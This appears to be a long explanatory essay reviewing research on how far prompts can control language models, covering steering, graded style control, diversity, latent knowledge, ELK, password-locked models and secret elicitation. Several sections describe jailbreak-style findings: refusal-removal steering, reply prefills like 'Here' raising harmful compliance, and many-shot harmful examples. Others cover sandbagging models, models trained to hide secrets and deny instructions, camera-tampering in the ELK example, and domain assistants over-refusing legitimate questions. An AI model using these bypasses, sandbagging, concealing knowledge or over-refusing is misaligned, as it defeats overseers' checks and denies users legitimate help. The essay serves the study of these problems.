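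Trained assistants fall somewhere between the sorting network and the player piano. Post-training gives them a lot of practice at carrying out procedures given in the prompt, which is some reason to think that prompts can program them to a degree. But none of these theorems establishes how far prompts can program a model that people actually use.

### Internal states that no prompt creates

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, almost surely, no prompt can create the internal states that activation steering produces by adding a vector.

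The main idea is a counting argument. A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could list all possible prompts. In a given model, each prompt produces one state at its last token in a given layer. That state is a vector of real numbers, and because real numbers form a continuum, no list can include every such vector. A steering vector chosen at random moves the state to a new point, and the probability that some prompt produces exactly that point is zero.

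Researchers usually compute steering vectors by subtracting one average of the model's own states from another, as Karvonen did for chess skill. Because such a vector is not random, it might conceivably lead straight to another prompt's state. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues use the fact that the steered state and the other prompt's state both vary smoothly with the model's weights, in a strict sense that leaves only two possibilities. Either the two states coincide for every setting of the weights, or they coincide only on a set of settings that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. The paper eliminates the first possibility by constructing a setting in which the states differ. Models start training from random weights, and earlier work indicates that ordinary training does not create such coincidences. Even if someone chose a vector that forced one match, the states at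 the next token would almost surely differ.

But the theorem is about exact equality of states, and different states can lead to the same text because the model's top choice for the next token stays the same across a region of states. The argument would apply even to a steering vector too weak to change a single word of the output. So when Mishra and colleagues write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, they claim more than they have proved. The paper leaves open whether some prompt creates a state close to the steered one.

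The counting argument also weakens on a real computer, which stores numbers with limited precision. If a state consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 2,000 tokens than possible states, so counting alone no longer guarantees that some states are unreachable. Some probably still are, since prompts are unlikely to spread evenly over the states, but showing this would take a different argument. Mishra and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover such rounding, although their experiments gave similar results on a model with four-bit weights.

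Those experiments used three small open models and two kinds of steering, one to remove refusals and one to make the model act "evil". A program that recovers a prompt from the states that prompt produced worked on ordinary states but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers instead took the closest matching token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and running the recovered prompt gave the unsteered answer.

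They also put up to 64 examples of harmful requests being answered into the prompt. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its internal states had moved further from the steered ones. This supports the claim that steering and prompting work differently inside the model, and shows that a prompt can produce similar behaviour without reproducing the steered states.

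Mishra and colleagues also tested a much shorter intervention in the text, forcing replies to begin with the word "Here". This raised the rate at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% under steering. (They judged compliance by searching the replies for set phrases, which is a rough measure.) In a version of the model with extra safety training, the same trick produced 0% compliance, while steering produced 91%. This is the paper's best candidate for a behaviour that steering can produce and text cannot, but a different prompt might still work.

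### Finding a prompt and relying on it

Saying that a prompt can produce some behaviour may mean that such a prompt exists, that somebody can find it, that a person reading it can tell what behaviour is being requested, or that it works on inputs other than those used to find it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Bhargava and colleagues show that a great many prompts exist. But Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that for some sets of questions, every transformer of the standard design they study has at least one set of answers that no text prompt of practical length can produce. They add that this doesn't contradict *Ask, and it shall be given*, which relies on a specially constructed transformer.

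Finding a suitable prompt can be hard even when one exists. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable text prompt exists is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network and a task, such that a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The problem is NP-complete even when the task is a single question with a single answer. Like Pachet and Roy's result on conditioning, this one concerns the worst case, and Bhargava and colleagues' search usually succeeded on ordinary models with easy targets. But the result is a reason for caution about safety tests that rely on searching, because a search that finds no jailbreak may have missed one.

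A prompt found by search may be an unreadable string of unrelated fragments, which gives a reader no basis for predicting what it will do to a new text, as they could with "Translate the following into French". Bhargava and colleagues' figures are therefore a better guide to what an attacker with a search program and the model's weights could do than to what a person can achieve by writing instructions.

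Their prompts also only had to work once, because the program searched for a new one for each passage and target. Yu and colleagues calculate how many examples are needed to be confident that a prompt's success will carry over to new inputs. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, their formula requires about 90,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new inputs is within 10 percentage points of the rate on the examples. This covers the worst case, in which a search picked the prompt from all possible ones because it did well on those same examples. If someone wrote the prompt before seeing the examples, ordinary statistics gives the same guarantee with fewer than 200.

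The length of the text also affects how reliably a prompt works. Yu and colleagues prove that if an answer is long enough compared with the prompt, the prompt barely changes the average probability of the answer's tokens. The prompt may strongly influence the start of the answer, but its influence fades as the model's own text accumulates. Wolf and colleagues had already argued in 2023, in general terms, that later context can outweigh an earlier constraint. Both results fit the finding that models obey a rule less often as a conversation gets longer.

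A prompt that is too long compared with the question and answer causes the opposite problem, where the model gives nearly the same answer to every question with the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues advise keeping a prompt's length roughly in proportion to the answer's. Their theorems prove that these effects appear at some length in any given network, but not that people use prompts of that length, and their experiments are only small demonstrations. Current assistants give different answers to different one-line questions after a system prompt of several thousand tokens, so a prompt must be much longer than that to make their answers nearly the same.

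## Can a prompt set how much of a property the output has?

People who ask for formal text usually want a certain degree of formality. A letter to a bank should be formal, but less so than a treaty. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) splits this kind of control into three requirements. The desired degree has to be reachable, meaning that some allowed input produces it. The model has to be controllable, meaning that it can reach that degree from any starting point, such as any earlier conversation. The control has to be calibrated, meaning that the degree in the output matches the degree requested. A model can meet the first two requirements and still fail the third, for example by consistently writing more formally than the prompt requests.

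Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues sample them. They divide the scale into N bands and look for every band that at least a fraction p of inputs lead to. The chance of missing a particular one of these bands in m random tries is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With ten bands and a p of 5%, 104 tries are enough to find every such band with 95% confidence. A band that never turns up may still be reachable through some rare prompt, but not through ordinary requests.

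### Asking for a number

Cheng and colleagues asked three small open models to write stories with a given formality between 0 and 1, and scored the results with a separate neural network. Each conversation started from a different, unrelated opening. After each story, the model received an automatic reply with the requested and actual scores and whether the story was too formal or too informal. A value counted as controllable if the model could get within 0.1 of it from at least 90% of the openings.

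Without examples, none of the three models could cover the whole range in five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal text. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Qwen3-4B was also the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09. The models often went well past the target when they responded to feedback, whereas a person whose story scored 0.8 against a target of 0.6 would make it slightly less formal. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B overshot more when they had examples.

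Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models of different sizes, without examples. The largest, with 14 billion weights, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random output would miss by 0.33. The comparison with random output is a generous one. A model that ignored the request and always wrote at 0.5 would also miss by 0.25 on average. The 14-billion-weight model did respond to the request, since its scores tended to rise with the number it was given, but it was no more accurate than that. (The paper's text gives this test five turns and a figure caption gives it one, so it is unclear how much feedback the model had.)

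One objection is that "formality 0.3" has no agreed meaning. The scale came from the scoring network, and a human writer who had never seen it would also miss the target. This may be why examples helped so much. The same small models could do far better on a familiar scale. Gemma3-4B, for example, was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for strings of a given length between 1 and 10.

Reading level is a fairer test because it has a public scale. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-5-mini, grok-4.1-fast and gemini-3-flash on passages at five levels of difficulty. Each level was a band of US school grades, and a passage's grade was the average of four standard formulas based on features such as sentence length. With a single prompt, the models' passages fell in the right band 31.6%,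 21.1% and 31.6% of the time, respectively. The models came within about 10% of the requested length, helped by software that corrected for their tendency to write too little.

All three models made the same kind of error. The target rose by two grades between the second level and the third, from 9 to 11, while the passages' actual grade level rose by roughly ten, from about 6 or 7 to about 17. The levels came out in the right order, but the steps between them were much too large.

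The researchers then used a program that measured each passage, asked the model to replace words or restructure sentences, and kept an edit only if it moved the score towards the target and preserved most of the original names, numbers and keywords. This brought the success rate to between 92.5% and 98.8%, usually within two rounds. This part used DeepSeek-v3.2 instead of gemini-3-flash, and the models edited existing passages instead of writing new ones. The result is partly circular, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because the program chose edits using the same score that defined success, and nobody checked whether human readers found the passages easier or harder. But it suggests why feedback in conversation was less effective. When the models in *GenCtrl* overshot, they continued from the overshoot, whereas this program discarded such edits.

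Most tests of graded control use small open models. The three commercial models in the reading test are newer, but they are their developers' faster, cheaper versions, and no published test seems to cover the leading models of 2026. Larger models may well do better, as they did in *GenCtrl*, though most of the improvement in calibration there came from increasing the size of small models.

Other researchers have looked for better ways to set the amount of a property. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compares written settings such as "formality: 2/7" with a slider that acts on the model's token probabilities, and finds that the slider follows the intended scale more closely. *Persona Dosing* (2026) calibrates activation steering so that a user can request, say, 20 or 80 units of sycophancy, but the calibration holds for the average over many answers, not for each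 one.

### Changes nobody asked for

Changing one property of a text often changes others. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured this by asking models to rewrite news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and plot summaries. The study scored every text for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and rescaled each score to between 0 and 1. Each text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request is an arrow from the original text to the point the user wants.

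The model's error has two parts. Miscalibration is how far the rewrite falls short of the target or overshoots it along the arrow, divided by the arrow's length. The side effect is how far the rewrite moves at right angles to the arrow, divided by the total distance it moves.

Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, and the rewrite raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than requested, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total change was 0.5. The unrequested change in formality was 0.4, so the side effect is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

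In a test with 2,048 requests, larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 0.455 with 70 billion. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the prompts used words such as "slightly" and "much" instead of numbers. Side effects improved much less. The best of the Llama models, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median side effect of 0.718, which corresponds to moving about 46 degrees off the requested direction. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen followed the same pattern.

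The figure of 0.718 includes more than changes to attributes the user never mentioned. Each request named three of the four attributes, and changing those three in the wrong proportions would also count toward the figure. A simpler test with only two attributes gives clearer evidence. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to make a text harder to read without mentioning formality, it tended to make the text more formal as well.

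Even exact conditioning on one property would shift others correlated with it. If difficult texts tend to be formal, then keeping only the difficult ones raises the average formality. A user who wants harder text at the same formality has to condition on both, and fewer texts satisfy both. The results fit this explanation. The median distance between target and rewrite was 0.404 when a request followed the usual correlation, such as harder and more formal, and 0.535 when it went against it, such as harder and less formal.

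The researchers tried telling the model to change nothing else, giving it specific advice on what to edit, and asking it to explain its edits, but side effects remained severe. Drawing several rewrites and keeping the best one worked better, which shows that the model could produce better rewrites even though no prompt in the study made them likely. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B had a median total error of 0.404, slightly better than the 0.429 of a single attempt by GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031.

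Reinforcement learning on two of the attributes cut the average total error of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.300 to 0.119. Its average side effect did not improve (0.147 before, 0.160 after). However, the original model had returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects, and the retrained model stopped doing this.

### More specific requests

A request can also be more or less specific about how the text should show a property. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark that requests each property at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broadest instruction is to be highly enthusiastic, the next is to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific is to include the word "hooray". A language model graded the answers from 0 to 4 on whether they expressed the property, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

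In the paper's results, control degraded at finer levels mainly with activation steering, though the abstract reports more generally that it often degrades. Prompting remained effective. With a plain prompt and no examples, Gemma-2-9B's combined score averaged 2.96 at the broadest level, 3.21 at the middle one and 3.12 at the most specific. The best activation method's score fell from 2.94 to 1.72. Results were similar for the other two models, which had 7 and 8 billion weights.

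This is consistent with the poor results on formality and reading level, because asking for a particular word turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no condition, which models handle fairly well. A user who can't specify the right amount of enthusiasm can sometimes ask for a phrase that signals it, such as "hooray", although a text can contain that phrase without being enthusiastic.

### Asking for less ability

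A model told to act as a six-year-old may still answer that iron melts at 1,538 degrees Celsius. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* to show what happens when a request conflicts with post-training, which rewards knowledgeable and helpful answers. They told five open models to act as strong or weak mathematics students and gave them school-level word problems. Qwen-2.5-14B got 92.5% right as a strong student and 91% as a weak one.

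Dong and colleagues claim that standard prompting cannot produce weak students, but their results are mixed. Prompting alone lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 43%. Olmo, a model with 32 billion weights, scored 89% when prompted to act as a strong student and 19% as a weak one. The difficulty therefore depends on the model, but the results don't establish which part of its training is responsible.

A weak student gets particular questions wrong for particular reasons, so imitating one also takes more than getting questions wrong. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compares models with real Norwegian pupils on a reading test. The pupils got 68.7% of the answers right on average, and their scores varied widely. The models' scores were almost perfect and hardly varied, although the prompt included a warning that the student might not always answer correctly. Random guessing got only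 37.8% right, but it produced a distribution of scores closer to the pupils' than the models did.

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this "competence leakage", and it resembles what happens when a model has to answer as of an earlier date and uses later knowledge anyway. *StudentSim* (2026) adds the opposite failure, in which the imitation goes too far and the model misses problems that the student would solve. (A model that deliberately does badly in a test of its own abilities raises a separate problem, since there the tester wants its best work.)

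### Amplifying a system prompt

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to make the system prompt count for more. At every token, their software runs the model twice, once with the desired system prompt and once with an ordinary one such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, which software normally converts straight into a probability. The method first exaggerates the difference between the two runs:

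new score = s + α × (s − d)

Here s is the token's score under the desired prompt, d is its score under the ordinary prompt, and α sets the strength. When α is 0, the desired prompt works as usual. In terms of probabilities, the formula gives:

P(next) ∝ Pₛ(next) × (Pₛ(next) / P_d(next))ᵅ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the software has to rescale the results to add up to one. The ratio in brackets is large for tokens that are more likely under the desired prompt than under the ordinary one.

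Suppose the next token completes either the right answer to a sum or a wrong one. The right answer has a probability of 0.95 under the ordinary prompt and still has 0.8 under the weak-student prompt. But the wrong answer becomes four times as likely, rising from 0.05 to 0.2, and the method amplifies this change. The right answer's probability falls to 0.46 with α at 1 and to 0.15 with α at 2.

The measured scores show a similar drop (all figures are percentages of problems solved):

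| Model | Weak student, prompt alone | Weak, α = 1 | Weak, α = 2 | Strong student, prompt alone | Strong, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 81.5 |

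The strong student also got worse at the higher setting, so part of the weak student's decline there may come from general damage to the model. The lower setting, α = 1, gives better evidence that the method works as intended, because Qwen-2.5-14B still scored 90% as a strong student but fell to 31.5% as a weak one.

This method still doesn't give calibrated control. The prompt didn't specify how weak the student should be, so neither 31.5% nor 11% is the right answer. A teacher who wanted a student that solves half the problems would have to find the setting by trial and error. The same α also had quite different effects on different models. The method roughly doubles the computation and needs access to the model's logits, so the researchers tested it only on open models.

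Dong and colleagues also tested assistants restricted to one field, such as medicine, which should answer questions in that field and refuse others. Their main table shows acceptance of legitimate questions falling in all five models as α rises, although they write that it "remains stable or even increases". Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accepted 98.9% of legitimate questions with the prompt alone and 43.9% with α at 2, while its refusals of off-topic questions rose from 17.9% to 80.7%. Much of the apparent gain in obedience therefore came from the models refusing more questions of both kinds.

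The results support the claim better for a variant of the method. The researchers replaced the ordinary prompt with one that describes the unwanted behaviour, an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. With α at 3, Llama-3.1-8B still accepted 96.2% of legitimate questions and refused 62.8% of off-topic ones, and the other four models accepted more legitimate questions than before. But the variant did little against off-topic questions written to trick the model into answering. Llama refused 4.8% of those, and the other models refused fewer than they had with the prompt alone.

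### Asking for variety

Sometimes a user cares about the spread of outputs. They might want a hundred different jokes about coffee, or simulated survey respondents whose opinions vary as much as the public's. A single answer can't show whether such a request succeeded. Post-trained models tend to repeat the same few answers, which researchers call mode collapse.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who compare responses during post-training. They argue that people prefer familiar text, so that a response gets a higher rating if a base model would have found it more probable. If training rewards this preference, then among equally good responses the trained model's distribution becomes:

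P(response) ∝ P_base(response)ᵞ, where γ = 1 + b / β

Here b is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how strongly training holds the model to its original distribution. Whenever b is above zero, γ is above 1, and training shifts probability from rare responses to common ones. If a base model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and γ is 4, the trained model tells them about 87%, 11% and 2% of the time.

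To check that raters have this preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct. The response that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and they estimated b at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. Matching the pairs for correctness does not rule out other explanations. Clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case the raters were partly rewarding clarity.

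Asking a model for a single joke tends to produce the most typical one. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues ask for several responses at once, each with a probability, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The most typical reply to that request is a varied set, which they argue approximates the distribution the model learned in pretraining. This also turns part of the writing task into a reporting task, and Potash found that the best models handle conditional probabilities well when they only have to report numbers.

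In creative writing, this method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests, and recovered about two thirds of the diversity of the base model. The researchers tested larger models than most work on graded control has, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. More capable models benefited more from the method. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept returning the same few, such as California and Texas. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. In a simulation of people deciding how much to give to charity, the method also brought the distribution of donations much closer to that of real people.

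The variety that Verbalized Sampling produces may not come from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with simply asking a model to list all the answers it can. On questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's lists of up to 100 answers covered 92.8% of the valid ones with the simple request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. *PRISM* (October 2026) still describes mode collapse in post-trained models and finds that existing methods rarely let users produce diversity on demand.

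Covering many answers is enough for someone collecting ideas. But a simulated population also has to give each answer as often as real people do, and a list of opinions doesn't show how many people hold each one. The comparison with simple lists measured only coverage, so it doesn't show whether written probabilities help match those frequencies, as they seemed to do for the donations and the states.

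## How much of what a model knows can prompting bring out?

When a model gives a correct answer that would be hard to guess, it has shown that it knows the answer. A model that answers wrongly or refuses may still know the answer, and a different prompt might have brought it out.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does a task well when prompted, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt does not supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask for a translation by a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. One successful reasonable prompt proves that a model possesses an ability, while disproving it would require ruling out every reasonable prompt.

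Prompting can fail to bring out a model's knowledge for several reasons. The model may be unable to retrieve a fact stored in its weights. It may have learned to produce the answers people would give, including their mistakes. Or its training may have led it to withhold information. A wrong answer can look the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

### Facts that a model cannot retrieve

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared what three open models express in their outputs with what a probe could read from their internal states. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not come up. They measured knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and taking the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

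They scored answers in several ways. Two used only the model's output probabilities, either the probability that it would generate the answer or the probability that it would output "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. A third used a linear probe, trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the model's internal states.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave the following scores:

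| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

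The probe beat the best output score for every model and every type of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, so if the output score had ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would have ordered 70% correctly. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. A second, stricter count gave 7.2%. This limits the gain from sampling more answers. Using the probe to pick from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the same method would have reached 32.0%.

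This is knowledge in the sense that a person who can't think of a name may still recognise it in a list. A thousand samples on an obscure question probably produce many more candidates than the Volvo question had. If most questions had as few, chance alone would often put the correct answer first, and the 9% figure would mean little. There is also some evidence that the probe had learned more than to prefer probable answers. Its training pairs could have taught it only that, because they matched the model's most probable answer, when that was correct, with a randomly sampled incorrect answer. But a probe that had learned only to prefer probable answers would have given a very low rank to an answer that never appeared in the samples.

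### Is the knowledge really hidden?

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most "hidden" knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" to all 1,200.

A probe could still tell the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. Its AUC was 0.964, meaning it scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one 96.4% of the time. The margin between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" also contained most of this information, with an AUC of 0.887. The model favoured "yes" for both kinds of conclusion, but more strongly for valid ones. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and a prompt with four worked examples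 did about as well. For the 8-billion-weight model in the same family, the AUCs of the probe and the margin were nearly equal, at 0.989 and 0.980.

A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their measure depends only on how the answers rank, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Villuri and colleagues' claim about earlier work therefore goes beyond what their logic test supports. Their result on free-form answers is harder to dismiss, because ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A probe might therefore be detecting the form of an answer instead of its truth.

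*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model has information about its own correctness that other models lack. On questions where the models disagreed, this information gave an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematical reasoning. These results suggest the true gap is smaller than 40% in many settings, though probably not zero for facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording of each question, to save computation. An answer that never appears after one wording might appear readily after another. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying the prompt, which let them study commercial models whose internal states are not public. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears, or a question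 placed in the same passage. They counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two asking for the fact in its original direction and two in reverse. A model might, for example, correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail the reverse question of which famous band played its first gig there.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Obscure facts were almost as likely to be encoded as popular ones but much less likely to be recalled. Reversing a question made it harder to answer in free text but not in a multiple-choice test, so again the models could recognise answers they could not produce.

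Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model that passed each of the four tests 90% of the time, with independent failures, would count as knowing only 66% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues chose this contrast because they hold that a model that really knows a fact should still answer correctly when the question is reworded. But a user who asks one question in one direction will see a lower failure rate than the headline figures.

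Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. If a model misses 30% of facts at first, about 11–18% would remain out of reach. The gain is surprising because a question such as who founded a company has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that the extra tokens give the model more computation, regardless of their content, and that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to recall. But when the model invents a related fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false.

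This makes "think about it first" one of the better prompts for recall. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers give the model only the first token of an answer and see whether it can complete the rest. They also supply false beginnings for comparison, since a correct first token gives away part of the answer. The test is useful for diagnosis, but it can't help someone find an answer they don't know, because they would need to supply its first token.

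### What a human observer would say

Better recall doesn't help if a model has learned to answer a slightly different question from the one asked. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses these predictions to look for actions that lead to good-looking footage, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. To predict the footage accurately, the model has to take the tampering into account, but a person watching the footage would not see it. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train such a model to report what it knows.

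Their main example, reproduced in *Core assumptions of ELK*, is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Suppose its owners train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", using cases in which they think they know the answer. The system could learn to report the facts, or it could learn to report what a human observer would conclude:

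| What happens | Honest answer | Observer's conclusion | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and loops old footage | No | Yes | Yes, if the case is included |

Both policies fit the first two rows perfectly, so these cases can't teach the system which one its owners want. The third row could, but the owners have been fooled and would label it "yes", so including it would penalise the honest policy and reward the other. With better tools or more time, the owners could label some harder cases correctly, but the two policies would still differ on exactly the cases that fooled the owners.

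The same problem affects prompts such as "tell me the truth". If training rewarded a model for answers that people judged to be true, the model could treat the prompt as a request for answers that people would judge to be true. A base model has a similar problem because it learns to predict what people write after "the truth is", which is usually what they believe. Wentworth's cheap fusion generator is an example, since the model might have learned physics that no human author knew.

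The argument shows that honest answers are not guaranteed, but not that they are unlikely. Training tends to favour what is easier to learn, and if a model already represents whether the diamond is there, reporting that might be easier to learn than working out what a person would conclude. But a model trained on human text has also had a lot of practice predicting what people say. Neither consideration clearly outweighs the other.

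A solution could be useful without covering every kind of knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a notice for one of Christiano's talks, Gerlach reports Christiano's argument that a solution would go much of the way towards safe deployment even if it worked only for the easiest knowledge, which the model clearly has and which people can readily put into words. Whether the diamond is in the vault is one such case, but many of the concepts a system uses to model the world may have no human equivalent.

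This problem is hard to study directly because researchers would need a question on which the model knows more than the people checking its answers. They therefore usually train models to hide something the researchers already know.

### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well at a task only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. When given the password, one model could write code as well as a 7-billion-weight model, but without it, only about as well as a 1-billion-weight model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

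Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover most of the ability. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one demonstration was often enough. The multiple-choice test MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one type of problem also unlocked other types, including some locked with a different password. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, provided the demonstrations were not too bad.

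One demonstration can hardly teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. After training on several hundred demonstrations, it is harder to tell whether the training brought out an old ability or taught a new one. Researchers can find out for a password-locked model by giving it the password and checking what it does. They have no such check for a model that might be hiding an ability without having been trained to.

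*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test, by having one team build locked models and another try to identify them. Methods that used only the models' inputs and outputs failed because the locked models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Probes showed promise, but the second team had trouble interpreting and validating them and didn't trust the results. Training worked much better. A single correct demonstration from the same task fully restored every locked model's performance.

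These locks may have been unusually easy to break. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that a model that reasons its way to underperforming may be harder to unlock than one trained to respond to a password. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a test model reveals its hidden knowledge easily, a method's success may show only that the model was poor at hiding it. According to the paper, test models should keep withholding the knowledge under pressure and also show evidence of still having it, since a low score may otherwise mean that the knowledge is gone. One stage of the paper's training makes models more resistant to prompting, and a later stage makes them more resistant to fine-tuning. The success of single demonstrations in earlier tests may therefore not carry over to these more resistant models.

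### Secrets

A model can also hide a fact while acting on it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to do this. One gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed encoded instructions but denied receiving any. The third tailored its answers to the user's gender, for example when giving health advice, but denied knowing it. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret using various techniques.

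Asking directly seldom worked, because the researchers had trained the models to resist it. The most effective technique was to start the model's reply with something like "My secret is:" and let it continue. Another technique was to have the model write the user's next message. These techniques revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, though guessing the gender would succeed half the time because there were only two options. They mostly failed on the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that English token. Asking for the word in another language helped.

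Reading the models' internal states improved the guesses in most settings, but by less. A model may not need to use its secret when it refuses to answer, so there may be little of it to find there. Internal readings had looked much better in an earlier draft of the paper. The researchers then found that their narrow training data had left traces of the secrets throughout the models' internal states. When they added ten times as much unrelated data, the advantage shrank. An internal method can therefore look stronger on models trained for an experiment than it would on ordinary models.

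The winning techniques still only set text in the model's context, but ordinary users often can't apply them because many chat products don't let users write the beginning of the model's reply. The techniques also work very differently from an instruction to be honest. Like the forced "Here" in Mishra and colleagues' experiments, they put the model past the point where it would have refused.

### Honesty prompts

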